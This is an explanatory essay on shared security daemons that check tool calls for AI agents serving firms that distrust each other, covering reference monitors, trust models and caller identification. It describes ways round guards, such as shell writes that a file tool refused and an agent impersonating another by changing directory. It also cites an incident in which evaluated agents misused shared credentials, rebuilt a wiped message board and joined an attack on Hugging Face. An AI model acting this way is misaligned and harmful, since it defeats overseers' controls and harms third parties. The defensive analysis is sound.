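# Shared security daemons for AI agents that do not trust one another

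## What is a shared guard, and what would agents that distrust one another ask of it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a mail account or a firm's ordering system. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which a person states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another until the task is complete. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

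Tool calls have real effects, so many deployments put a component called a guard between the agent and its tools to check each action before it takes effect. The guard is often a daemon, a long-running background process that serves requests from other programs. When one daemon checks the calls of many agents, it is a shared guard, and those agents are its fleet. The operator is whoever runs the guard and its host machine and can change their configuration.

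Sharing a guard saves work because the operator maintains only one process, one credential store and one log. It seems harmless when all the agents belong to one person or one close team. Difficulties start when the fleet is divided by a trust boundary, where one side does not rely on the other's good behaviour.

Suppose one firm, Acme, buys valves and another, Bolt, sells them. Acme's purchasing agent and Bolt's sales agent run on one host behind one daemon, perhaps because both firms use the same trading platform. Acme has told its agent to pay at most €50 a valve. Bolt would charge €50 if it knew this limit, so Acme must keep it secret from Bolt, even though the two agents have to exchange offers and every call they make passes through the same daemon.

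### The path of one tool call

Suppose Acme's agent decides to offer €42. The model only produces text, here the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, turns that text into a request and sends it to the daemon. The daemon works out which agent sent the request and checks the request against that agent's rules. If the rules allow the offer, the daemon adds the credential that the ordering system requires (so the agent never needs to hold it), calls the tool, passes the answer back and writes a record. If the rules forbid the offer, the daemon sends the agent a refusal and does not call the tool.

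*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) presents a guard that runs six checks on each call an agent makes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. The guard first checks that the call matches the tool's declared format, then that the agent's trust tier permits the tool. Next it applies a rate limit, searches for known attack phrases, uses a language model to assess whether the call is dangerous, and applies twelve policy rules. It logs each decision in a record that contains a hash, a short fingerprint, of the previous record, so that later tampering can be detected. Everything except the language model takes about 11 microseconds per call. The language model takes 358 milliseconds, about thirty thousand times as long.

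The guard has to check Acme's offer of €42 before it is sent to Bolt. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor that sits on the host outside the agent, points out that an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as it leaves. That monitor runs on every event in both directions, so it covers what comes back to the agent as well as what goes out. It also has to tell the agent about a refusal, because otherwise Acme's agent might carry on negotiating as if Bolt had received the offer.

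### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such a guard comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The study set three requirements for the monitor.

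- It must always be invoked. If the operator suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without that, nobody can know whether it works correctly or whether it really is always invoked.

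Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated the first requirement as the principle of complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. They drew two consequences that apply directly to shared guards. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and if it remembers the result of an earlier check to save time, it must update that result whenever somebody's authority changes.

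*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's requirements to deployed coding agents and concludes that rules written into the agent's prompt meet none of them. The model may nearly always follow these rules, but nothing forces it to.

Guards that use a language model struggle to meet the third requirement. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system whose failure can break its security guarantees. A monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. But removing the model can let more dangerous calls through. On a test of 101 tool calls (a small set, with Son's own labels), the full *Governed MCP* guard stopped 30 of 37 dangerous calls and wrongly stopped 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without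 the language model, it stopped only 10 of the 37.

How much this should worry Acme depends on what the guard has to decide. Fixed rules are bad at judging whether a call is "dangerous", because that depends on what the call means. They can determine exactly which agent made the call, whose credential it may use and which files it may open. Most of what Acme and Bolt need from each other requires only checks of this second kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, likewise recommends deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, which no manipulation of the agent's context can override.

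### Where the guard can sit

The easiest place to put the guard is in a library that a developer adds to the agent's program, which calls it before using a tool. Son explains why a library cannot confine the agent. It runs in the same memory and with the same rights as the code it is supposed to restrain, so that code can skip the check, replace it or change its result without exploiting any flaw in the library. Better programming does not help, because no boundary separates the library from the agent's code.

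A library catches honest mistakes, and the language model in a simple agent does not normally rewrite the program around it. An agent that can run code might. Acme also can't rely on a library check inside Bolt's agent, because Bolt writes and runs that agent and can delete the check.

A separate daemon has its own memory, and if the operator sets up the accounts properly, the operating system keeps the agents out of that memory, so they can only send the daemon requests. But the daemon checks only the calls that reach it. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, where "the agent" means the model, the code that drives it and every process that either of them starts. Li and colleagues experimented on three widely used coding agents and found that the access checks were in individual tools rather than around the whole process,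 so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the command shell.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses the kernel, the core of the operating system, to block network routes around the guard. A kernel rule refuses every connection that a tool process tries to open, except a connection to the guard, so the process cannot bypass the guard's checks. The rule covers only network traffic, so shared files and other local channels would need their own restrictions.

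*Governed MCP* moves the whole guard into the kernel of an experimental operating system, Anima OS. Agents run in a sandbox and must use functions that the kernel provides. This makes tampering much harder, but it does not by itself meet the other two requirements. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of code. Anderson rejected a commercial operating system of 1972 partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse and test. Lines and instructions are different units, but the same concern applies. Mediation is also incomplete. Son counted 59 paths from agents to the system, of which the guard covers 43 and ten need no verdict. The other six reach resources and were still open in July 2026. An earlier version of the work claimed full coverage of 123 paths, and Son withdrew the claim after the recount. Son also designed the system for a single tenant (a principal who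 shares infrastructure with others from whom the system must keep it apart) and notes that several tenants would need further barriers against leaks through the processor.

The guard can also sit on the network, as a gateway between the agents and remote services. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the services accept only the broker's credentials for requests that change something, so an agent can't make changes by going around the gateway. This works well for cloud services but doesn't cover files on the host or messages between two agents on the same machine.

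Where the guard runs also determines what it can check. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss browser agents, which act through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks makes little sense, so ceLLMate, one system they describe, checks the web requests that the clicks produce. The same problem arises in the kernel, where a rule about network destinations can stop a connection but cannot distinguish an offer of €42 from an offer of €50. The most plausible arrangement for Acme and Bolt is therefore a separate daemon that reads whole tool calls, with kernel rules that prevent both agents from bypassing it.

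### Whom each party has to trust

"Trust" in such a system can refer to three relations, any of which can hold without the others. Agents (or the firms behind them) rely on the guard to do its job. Agents may or may not rely on one another. Principals rely on the operator.

Recent research mostly assumes how agents relate to the guard. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) states the usual threat model, in which the attacker can influence what an agent reads and is told, and knows the tools and the policy, but cannot bypass the monitor or change the policy. *AgentKernel* (2026) likewise places the agent outside the trusted computing base and treats it as potentially adversarial. Both are sensible starting points for Acme and Bolt, but neither establishes whose policy the guard enforces when the agents it guards answer to different firms.

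Anderson's study is most useful on trust among the agents, because it focuses on attackers who are users with legitimate access. Air Force installations of the time mostly avoided that problem by clearing every user for the most secret information on the machine, which removed the internal threat "by definition". Anderson's companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), describes this practice as treating all users as equally reliable. The single-trusted-fleet assumption does the same for agents by placing all those behind one guard inside one trust boundary. The agent platform OpenClaw builds its trust model on this assumption, which fails once an agent like Bolt joins the fleet.

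Acme may be satisfied with the daemon's code and still worry about who runs it, because on an ordinary machine the operator can read the daemon's memory, edit its rules or replace it. If Acme is the operator, Bolt has to rely on the firm it is bargaining with. A neutral platform is better, but both firms then depend on its honesty and competence. Saltzer and Schroeder saw such dependence as a reason to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, since a mechanism that serves all users has to satisfy every one of them, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or a few.

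### Different principals and different trust levels

A firm can have reason to distrust its own agents. Suppose Acme runs a second agent that reads suppliers' web pages. A page can contain text that the model treats as instructions, an attack called prompt injection, and the agent may then act for whoever wrote the page. The Frontier Model Forum warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, and mentions the proposal that no agent should have all three. Acme can impose this rule by letting one agent read the web and another know the maximum price. It has to build that separation, though. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, sub-agents inherited the permissions of the agent that started them.

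Acme and Bolt differ from this case in who has authority. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating agents, defines a principal as the entity an agent acts for and is accountable to. A session is multi-principal if two or more independent principals each have at least one agent in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents. By that definition, Acme's two agents form a single-principal system, however little Acme trusts one of them. Independent principals can also work for the same company. In one of the paper's examples, two engineers on the same team have coding agents that edit the same files, and neither engineer has authority over the other's agent.

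When agents belong to different firms, nobody can settle a dispute by decree, though the technical barriers may look the same as within one firm. Acme can decide a conflict between two of its own agents, but if its agent conflicts with Bolt's, the firms need an agreement, a rule they accepted beforehand or an arbiter. Qian and colleagues add that agents of different principals may have reasons to misreport what they did, and that each principal must be able to verify the record for itself. They argue that MCP and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for delegating tasks between agents, assume a single principal and so leave these matters open.

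### What each firm would want

Saltzer and Schroeder sort security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, and note that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Acme and Bolt would each want five guarantees from the daemon: one against each of these three violations, one that it identifies callers, and one that it limits what each caller may do.

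1. Correct attribution of calls. If the log shows that Acme's agent accepted a price of €48, then Acme's agent made that call, and Bolt's agent has no way to make calls in Acme's name. This is easy to take for granted. Anderson noted that in most systems of the time a service function could not determine which program had called it.
2. Separate authority. Each agent can use only the tools, credentials and permissions that its own principal has granted. If Bolt's agent could get the daemon to place an order with Acme's login, the daemon would be a confused deputy, a program induced to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.
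3. Confidentiality. Bolt's agent cannot read the €50 limit, and it cannot infer the limit from side channels, unintended signs such as which offers the daemon refuses or how long it takes to answer. The strictest version of this is noninterference: nothing that Acme's agent does makes any difference to what Bolt's agent observes.
4. Integrity of rules and records. Bolt cannot raise Acme's spending limit to €60, or delete the record of an offer that it now regrets.
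5. Continued service. Bolt's agent cannot block or badly delay Acme's calls when a deadline is near. *Governed MCP* shows how this can go wrong without any break-in. Its language model judges one call at a time, in order of arrival, at about 2.8 calls per second, so a busy agent holds up everyone behind it.

These demands can conflict. Bolt may want proof that the daemon treated its offers fairly, and Qian and colleagues want the record to show each principal who decided what, and on what information. But a record that explains why the daemon refused to let Acme's agent accept €51 would reveal Acme's €50 limit to Bolt.

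## Why do so many systems assume that all the agents trust one another?

Few documented guards offer Acme and Bolt all five guarantees, and some makers state in writing that they don't support such customers. The clearest example is OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose agents people talk to through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack.

### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw runs a daemon, the Gateway, which many agents can share. It authenticates callers, applies the tool policy and routes messages to the right conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each Gateway should serve one trust boundary, which may contain a single operator or "a mutually trusting team". The project does not support users who distrust one another on the same Gateway, and tells them to run separate ones, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

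As a result, everyone who can message an OpenClaw agent shares the agent's authority over its tools. If the agent can run commands, then in effect they all can. Anyone who can edit the Gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator. A team can give its members named roles that limit what their connections may do, but OpenClaw treats these roles as guardrails for collaboration, not as isolation between tenants.

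A session is one conversation with its stored history, and the Gateway uses its key to match messages to that conversation. The key does not grant any permissions, but a developer who saw separate keys for Acme and Bolt might wrongly conclude that the Gateway was keeping the two firms apart.

By default, an OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read, search and message the sessions of every agent on the Gateway, including other users' transcripts. With these defaults, Bolt's sales agent could search for "valve" and find the conversation in which Acme set its €50 limit. Sandboxing Acme's agent would not prevent this, because a sandbox limits which sessions an agent can reach but does not hide that agent's own transcript from the others. The operator would have to sandbox Bolt's agent or narrow the visibility setting. OpenClaw provides that setting for agents with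 different trust levels inside one boundary, but its guidance for adversaries is still to use separate Gateways.

The project treats security reports the same way. It normally closes those that assume hostile tenants on one Gateway, mistake a session key for proof of a user's rights, or call the default visibility a vulnerability in itself. OpenClaw's audit command lists ordinary multi-agent defaults as information and raises a warning only if it also finds signs of a trust boundary. This is consistent, since a user who reads a teammate's session has not bypassed any barrier that OpenClaw promised, but it means that a firm that misjudged what OpenClaw protects cannot expect a patch.

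OpenClaw widened the wording of that scope during 2026. In May, it described a personal assistant with "one trusted operator boundary per gateway", and recommended one user per machine with one Gateway for that user. By September, the main case it described included a team whose members trust one another. The change is smaller than it looks, because the May guidance already accepted an agent shared by one company team for business purposes only. I think it still matters, because a single operator has nobody else on the Gateway to distrust, while trust within a team depends on who its members are, and they can change while the software stays the same.

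### What other designs trust

Other developers make different assumptions about how agents will behave. EdgeCitadel is a runtime for groups of agents that puts one daemon on every host, and Airlock is a controller on top of it that stops bad output from spreading after an alert. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes both as designed for faults and for agents that do not adaptively evade the daemon's checks. That includes an agent that follows instructions planted in a web page, but not one that studies the daemon to find a way around it, which Bolt could build.

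*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes a runtime from Amazon researchers, makes the harsher assumption that an attacker's text has already taken over the model. The model can still do whatever its grant, the agent's list of permissions, allows. Each agent receives its grant from a parent agent or a human, and the chain starts with a human whom the system trusts. One daemon runs per user per host. It wakes sleeping agents and delivers their mail, but the checks on actions run inside each agent's own session, so the daemon is not a shared guard in the full sense. *L3M* also warns that limiting an agent's authority does not keep secrets, because an agent that is allowed to read a key and publish files can publish the key.

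*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) deals with what happens after a person approves an action. After a user approves one reimbursement email, a compromised agent might change the recipient just before sending, or the mail service's reply might get lost and the agent might send the email twice. AID-Guard therefore checks the exact request again at the moment of sending, and allows no replacement until it has evidence that the original had no effect and can no longer go through. In the paper's tests with an attacker in full control of the agent's proposals, it blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matching legitimate requests. This is a strong result against hostile agents, but the design assumes an approving user and a host controlled by a trusted maintainer. It also excludes side channels and denial of service, so it does not guarantee Acme and Bolt full confidentiality or continued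 service.

Microsoft (2026) gives its Agent Governance Toolkit the most ambitious description, calling the toolkit's guard, a policy engine, "the kernel for AI agents". A Microsoft post on the toolkit's architecture compares most agent frameworks to a computer on which every program runs as root, the account with unlimited rights. The policy engine checks actions as a kernel does, but it does not provide a kernel's isolation. *AgentKernel*, which proposes a rival design, quotes Microsoft's description of the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation" and adds that the agents and the policy engine share a single process. The third-party guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* reports that the project's documentation recommends separate containers for agents that need stronger isolation. Without separate containers, the toolkit has the same weakness as any library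 check, and one agent's hostile code could also alter another agent's data.

| Design | What it trusts | What it is meant to withstand | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Everyone inside the Gateway's boundary, and anyone who can edit its configuration | Strangers who message an agent; a manipulated model, within limits that the operator sets | Users of one Gateway who distrust one another |
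| EdgeCitadel with Airlock, from Zhan and colleagues | The operating system, the daemons, the message broker, the central coordinator and the gateway for outside actions | Faulty output, planted instructions, actions outside an agent's scope, runaway use of resources | Agents that adapt to evade the checks |
| L3M, from Eisenach and colleagues | The human who writes the first grant, a small base of code, the Linux kernel, the model provider's interface | A model under an attacker's control | Side channels, denial of service, outside programs that write to the same data |
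| AID-Guard, from Tong and colleagues | The user's approval, the store of permissions, the component that holds credentials, the host | Agents and subagents under an attacker's full control | Side channels, denial of service, compromised hosts, undeclared routes around the guard |
| Agent Governance Toolkit, as *AgentKernel* describes it | All code in the process that agents and policy engine share | Actions that break the operator's policy | Isolation by the operating system |

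L3M and AID-Guard treat the agent as almost completely untrusted, but in both, authority still starts with a human whom the system trusts. A designer can therefore stop assuming that agents behave well and still assume that they all answer to the same side. Acme and Bolt need a guard that makes neither assumption.

### Why one boundary is the easy choice

Some makers built their systems for one person, so there were no tenants to separate. OpenClaw gave this reason when it called its product a personal assistant.

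Operating system design also favours a single trust boundary, although this is an inference and none of these makers gives it as a reason. Common desktop and server systems attach most file permissions to user accounts, so two programs under one account can usually read and change each other's files unless somebody adds a sandbox. OpenClaw stores session transcripts as ordinary files and warns that any process with access to them can read them. For stronger isolation between agents, it recommends separate accounts or hosts. A developer who runs all the agents under one account gets one trust boundary automatically and has to build any others.

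Agents that work on the same job also need to share information. Eisenach and colleagues explain that useful work goes on for hours or days among several agents and people, so its results have to outlast any single conversation. L3M keeps the agents' work and mail in a shared repository, and a parent agent can read the logs of all its descendants. Even so, by default an L3M agent can write only to its own descendants and to the agents above it, and sibling agents need a grant to exchange mail. OpenClaw's wider defaults suit a team whose members trust one another, but collaboration alone does not require them.

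Makers also want one set of rules. Microsoft, introducing a common format for agent policies, complains that enforcement is "scattered, framework-specific" and spread over prompts, application code and separate classifiers. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about companies' fleets of agents and adds that scattered logs make it hard to work out why a guard allowed an action. Its system keeps rules and logs in one place outside the agents. When the researchers added rules to the running system, all six basic rules took effect without any change to an agent. The system decided 27 of the full set of 30 test cases correctly, and the three errors came from how it matched values, not from failure to apply the new rule.

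One guard may also be cheaper to run, but this is an inference, since neither source compares costs. The argument from consistency supports using one policy format and perhaps one place to read the logs, but it gives Acme and Bolt no reason to share a process, because two daemons can load the same rules.

Strict controls can also keep agents from completing useful work, which probably makes developers slower to separate agents. On 37 command-line tasks, Eisenach and colleagues compared L3M agents that had a shell and no review with agents that had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. The share of tasks solved within three attempts was 41.7% with the shell and 27.0% with the restricted tools. The experiment tested restrictions on tools rather than separation between principals, and they had not tuned the system. By default, OpenClaw lets agents run commands on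 the host without asking for approval, which the project describes as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator.

### Harm that no single agent shows

The best argument for a shared guard is that some harm is visible only when several agents are watched together. Chen and colleagues give the example of a firm's payroll. An accounting agent reads salaries through the payroll system, and a finance agent puts the result into a budget report. Both steps are normal. A sales agent later sends the report to an outside customer, which is part of its job, and it may not know where the figures came from. If each agent had a separate guard, all three guards could approve the steps they saw, and the firm would still have leaked its payroll.

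OpenAgentFlow addresses this by giving the guard its own memory. Every action passes through one checkpoint, which records who is acting, on what, with which content and in which session. When a tool returns a protected value, the guard stores the value with its source. It then checks the content of later actions from any agent for stored values, so it does not rely on agents to report where their data came from.

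In one of the paper's worked traces, an agent looks up a contact in an address book. The guard allows this and records the contact's phone number and email address. It then blocks a later action that would write the number into a calendar entry, and it blocks an email with the same details. It allows a calendar entry that contains only the agenda. Reading the address book therefore restricts only the agents' later reuse of those values.

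The payroll case would probably be harder, and Chen and colleagues do not report testing it. A budget report is likely to contain totals, and the total of forty salaries matches none of the forty numbers in the guard's memory. The guard's further stages, which use a language model to judge what an action means, would have to detect that the total came from the payroll.

The tests that the authors did run are encouraging but narrow. The authors wrote 300 cases, 172 that the guard should block and 128 that it should allow. It decided 282 correctly (94%), missing eight harmful actions and blocking ten harmless ones. The errors cluster in two small groups of deliberately difficult cases. The fixed-rule stages missed all ten leaks in which the sensitive value was disguised, and blocked all ten harmless values that only looked sensitive, such as order numbers.

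On the same cases, AgentSpec, an existing rule checker, decided 128 correctly when given only the current action, the same score as a guard that allows everything. When also given the earlier actions in each case, it decided 279 correctly, three fewer than OpenAgentFlow. So most of the gain comes from seeing the history, and any guard with access to it could get close. Many of the cases can be decided without the history. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, decided 262 correctly from the current action alone, presumably because a phone number in a message often looks suspicious by itself. On a second suite of 200 more varied cases, Llama Guard decided only 102 correctly, while OpenAgentFlow decided 191. Half of that suite includes 14 cases in which data passed between agents, and OpenAgentFlow decided all of them correctly, though 14 is a small number on which to base claims about fleets.

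The larger test used AgentDojo-Traj, a public benchmark of 1,220 proposed tool calls, each with the user's request and the preceding history. OpenAgentFlow blocked 340 of the 352 unsafe calls and interfered with 17 of the 868 safe ones, for an accuracy of 97.62%. The language model it uses for difficult decisions scored 91.48% when it alone judged every call, which supports checking in stages. But each case ran in its own session and the guard carried nothing from one case to the next, so the test doesn't show whether a view across many agents helps.

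Better evidence for that view comes from the smart-home service that Zhan and colleagues built to test Airlock. A planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with a corrupted entry, and the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started to use it. Blocking the planner's output then still let 13 faulty commands per run reach the lamp, as many as with no intervention, because the assistant already had the faulty schedule. Blocking all device commands stopped those 13, but also stopped ten correct commands from an unrelated automation agent. Airlock, which had a record of what each agent had read, stopped all 13 faulty commands and let the ten correct ones through. These counts are averages over five runs, and Airlock started from an alert that already named the faulty schedule.

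The same paper cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, used shared credentials for a software repository to build a message board. The agents held these credentials legitimately, so a guard that checked only whether each agent was allowed to use the repository would not have stopped them. Staff stopped the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days new agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

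All of this is a good reason for Acme to put its own agents behind one guard, but a weaker reason for Acme and Bolt to share one. In the payroll example, the three agents work for the same firm, which is entitled to pool everything they read. A guard with one memory for Acme and Bolt would hold both firms' secrets, and its answer to one firm could depend on what the other firm's agent had read. Suppose it stored Acme's €50 limit as a protected value and then blocked a message from Bolt's agent because the message contained the number 50. Bolt would learn something about Acme's limit from the refusal. A neutral guard could still be useful for tracing bad data that passes from one firm to the other, but it would have to avoid this kind of leak. None of these tests involved agents whose principals had secrets from each other.

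### How the assumption can lapse unnoticed

Suppose Acme's purchasing team runs one OpenClaw Gateway for its own agents and leaves the session settings at their defaults. This is reasonable because everyone on the team is allowed to see everyone else's work. Later, the team hires a contractor who also works for Bolt to tidy its supplier records, and a colleague connects the contractor's agent to the Gateway.

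If that agent has tools and runs outside a sandbox, it can now search the purchasing team's transcripts and find the €50 limit. Even if the contractor is honest, a supplier's web page with planted instructions could trigger the same search. The Gateway would treat the search as normal use. The audit might warn the team if the configuration contained a sign of a second trust boundary, but here the boundary exists only in the contractor's other contract, which the software can't read. If someone at Acme later reported the exposure as a flaw, OpenClaw would close the report, because its documentation says to run a separate Gateway for each tenant.

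The assumption can also fail when no new agent is added. A team might let everyone in its Slack workspace message an agent and later admit guests from other firms to the workspace. OpenClaw warned in May that any permitted sender can steer such an agent's tools and may be able to extract files or credentials through them. Giving each sender a separate session helps with privacy, but every sender still directs the same agent with the same permissions.

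L3M requires one daemon per user, so a contractor with a separate account would get a separate daemon, which would make the contractor's arrival harder to overlook. That protection disappears if the team gives the contractor the password to its shared account, because the daemon would then serve Acme's staff and the contractor as one user. To notice the change, the operator has to keep track of whom each agent works for, which neither a session key nor a shared login shows.

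## How can the daemon know which agent is calling?

To apply a rule about a particular agent, the daemon must know which agent sent the request. When an order for valves at €50 each arrives, the daemon uses the sender's identity to choose a spending limit, a login for the ordering system and a name for the log. If Bolt's sales agent can send that order in Acme's name, the daemon will find that Acme's limit permits €50 and buy Bolt's valves with Acme's money, even though the rules are correct. The other four guarantees also depend on identifying the sender correctly.

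### A name in the request

The weakest method is to let each caller state its own name. Thrum, a small open-source daemon that carries messages between coding agents on a developer's machine, did this before version 0.9.0. Thrum doesn't check tool calls as a guard does, but it also needs to identify its callers. According to Thrum's *Local Security Model*, each request carried a field with the sender's name, and the daemon accepted the name without checking it. A script in a temporary folder could call itself "my-coordinator" and erase the coordinator's entire message history with one request, leaving no audit trail.

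File permissions gave some protection, because only processes run by the user who started the daemon could connect to its local socket. But a developer's agents usually all run as that user. The daemon also accepted WebSocket connections, which web pages can open. It did not check which site a page came from, so any website open in the developer's browser could send it requests.

Giving each agent a password would not reliably identify the caller if the agents share an account and can read each other's files, because any agent could read another's password.

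### What the kernel reports

The kernel can identify a caller without a password. Local programs often reach a daemon through a Unix socket, a connection point that exists only on that machine. The kernel sets up the connection, so it has its own information about the process at the other end. On Linux, the daemon can request this information with the SO_PEERCRED option, and the kernel returns the caller's process ID, user ID and group ID (Linux man-pages, *UNIX(7)*).

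The caller doesn't fill in these numbers. Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)*, the manual page for a similar function that returns only the user and group, states that a caller can change what the other side receives only by connecting under different credentials. An ordinary process can't normally do that without another user's password or administrator rights. Linux also lets a sender attach credentials to a message. The kernel makes an ordinary process give its own process ID, but Linux man-pages note that a sufficiently privileged process may give the ID of any existing process. The daemon can therefore trust these numbers only as far as it can trust whoever has administrator rights on the host.

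If Acme's and Bolt's agents run under the same account, they have the same user and group IDs. Their process IDs differ, but a process ID doesn't identify an agent until the daemon links the two, and the system can reuse the ID after the process ends. The kernel doesn't record which firm an agent works for.

The numbers are also set when a process connects, so if it passes its open connection to another process, the daemon will still get the first one's credentials. If Acme's harness carelessly lets a tool it starts inherit an open connection to the daemon, that tool can make calls as Acme's agent.

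Some Linux hosts can distinguish between agents running under the same account. SELinux, a security system built into the kernel, labels each process according to the host's policy, and a daemon can read the caller's label with a related option. This works only if someone has written a policy that gives the agents different labels and the agents cannot change their own.

### From process to directory to agent

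Thrum's *What's New* (2026) lists the replacement for claimed names under version 0.9.0, dated 23 April 2026. The daemon now looks up each caller in four steps:

1. It asks the kernel for the caller's process ID.
2. It uses that ID to find the directory in which the process is working.
3. It searches upward from there for the root of a Git repository, the folder that holds a project's code.
4. It compares that folder with the folders in which agents have registered. If one matches, the request gets that agent's identity.

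The daemon repeats the lookup for every request because an agent that connected before it registered would otherwise stay unidentified until it reconnected. The lookup takes about a millisecond on a long-lived connection. The daemon normally rejects a request that claims a name conflicting with the result. Other rules also depend on the agent's identity: only a message's author may edit or delete it, and an agent may bulk-delete only its own messages.

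Thrum's *System Architecture* adds an earlier step. The daemon searches upward through the calling process's parent processes, and if it finds one whose ID appears in an agent's identity file, it treats that agent as the caller. It uses the directory only if this search finds nothing.

Callers that match no agent can still use 32 of the daemon's methods. Most of these only read data, but they include fetching and listing messages and capturing a terminal's contents. Thrum describes this as a choice to err on the side of more access for reads. If Acme's agent had mentioned its €50 limit in a message, Bolt's agent could probably find it without impersonating anyone.

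### Gaps in the lookup

Sometimes the daemon cannot complete the lookup, for example because a short-lived process has already ended. Version 0.9.0 treated such callers as unknown and refused their write requests. This blocked shell commands from properly registered agents on macOS, so version 0.9.1, released a day later, went back to accepting the claimed name and logging a warning. A hostile process could try to cause this failure by sending a request with a false name and exiting at once. This is an inference from the documented behaviour, not a reported attack.

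Agents that share a directory are another exception. The lookup can identify the directory but must pick one of its agents arbitrarily, so if the caller claims to be a different agent registered there, the daemon accepts the claim. Thrum argues that this isn't forgery, because the kernel has verified that the caller belongs to the same directory. That is reasonable for test suites, where agents typically share a directory, but the daemon still can't tell which of them is calling.

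Registration is also open, because a new agent has no identity yet and the daemon must let unidentified callers register. According to Thrum's *Authentication Guide*, an agent supplies its own name, role and area of work, and can register over WebSocket as well as the Unix socket. Nobody has to confirm that an agent calling itself a "coordinator" is one, and the agent doesn't have to say which principal it works for. Human users can also send messages as an agent. The stored record keeps the user's name, but the interface shows the agent as the author by default.

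A more serious weakness is that one agent can pass as another by changing its working directory, though Thrum's documentation does not draw this conclusion. Operating systems let a process move to any folder that its user may enter. If Bolt's agent runs under the same account as Acme's, it can move into Acme's folder and then call the daemon. The kernel will report the correct process, and the daemon will find that process's current directory and identify the caller as Acme. Thrum's error message for unidentified callers includes instructions to do the same thing: "cd into a registered agent worktree and retry".

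The search through parent processes would stop the simplest version of this attack, since the caller would still descend from Bolt's registered agent. But Bolt could start a process that detaches from its parents. It could probably also edit Acme's identity file, which is an ordinary file in Acme's project folder. Thrum says the client "cannot influence" the kernel-based layer. This is true of the process ID, but the client can influence the directory that the daemon derives from it.

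Thrum's scheme prevents mistakes within a trusted fleet but does not separate hostile agents. This is still useful because agents and their tools often get identity wrong without any attacker. Before version 0.9.0, Thrum could silently record a command from the wrong folder under another agent's name. The daemon now returns an error instead. Thrum fixed two more such bugs in May 2026. In one, new terminal panes inherited settings from the daemon and took on the identity of the agent whose session had started the daemon. In the other, an agent's identity file ended up in the parent project's folder, so commands could run under the wrong agent's name.

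Moving the firms to separate accounts would not fix Thrum by itself. Its Unix socket admits only the user who started the daemon, so at least one firm could not connect that way. Other processes on the machine can connect through the WebSocket, but there the daemon does not look up the caller through the kernel and relies on the identity the caller supplies.

### Separate accounts and attested programs

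A daemon built for several parties can make better use of the kernel's report. Suppose the operator gives Acme's agent one user account and Bolt's agent another, creates a socket that both may open, and records which user ID belongs to which firm. Bolt's agent can still change directories, but doing so doesn't change its user ID. The daemon can therefore apply a separate set of rules to each firm. If Acme also wants the daemon to distinguish its web-reading agent from the agent that knows the €50 limit, those two need separate accounts as well.

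A container packages a group of programs with its own view of the system, and the daemon can identify it by the socket through which its requests arrive. The specification for SPIFFE, a set of open standards for giving programs identities, mentions that the software that starts containers can place a separate socket in each one. This works as long as nobody mounts Acme's socket in Bolt's container.

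A table of user IDs becomes hard to maintain by hand across many machines. Workload attestation replaces it with a central register and a check of each program's properties. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, one implementation of the SPIFFE standards, does this. A central server stores the properties a program must have to receive each identity. A SPIRE process on each machine first proves to the server which machine it is on, for instance with an identity document from the cloud provider.

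When a program asks a local service for its identity over a Unix socket, the service gets the program's process ID from the kernel and uses it to collect the program's properties. If these match an entry, the program receives a signed certificate or token that other services can check. The program doesn't need an initial password, which would itself have to be delivered safely. SPIFFE forbids the local service from requiring callers to authenticate directly.

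Both SPIRE and Thrum start from a process ID, but SPIRE relies on entries an operator wrote in advance and can check properties that a program cannot easily choose for itself. The documentation page *Agent plugin* lists these properties for Unix systems: the user and group, the path of the program file, and a hash of that file. The last two are off by default and require extra rights for the local process.

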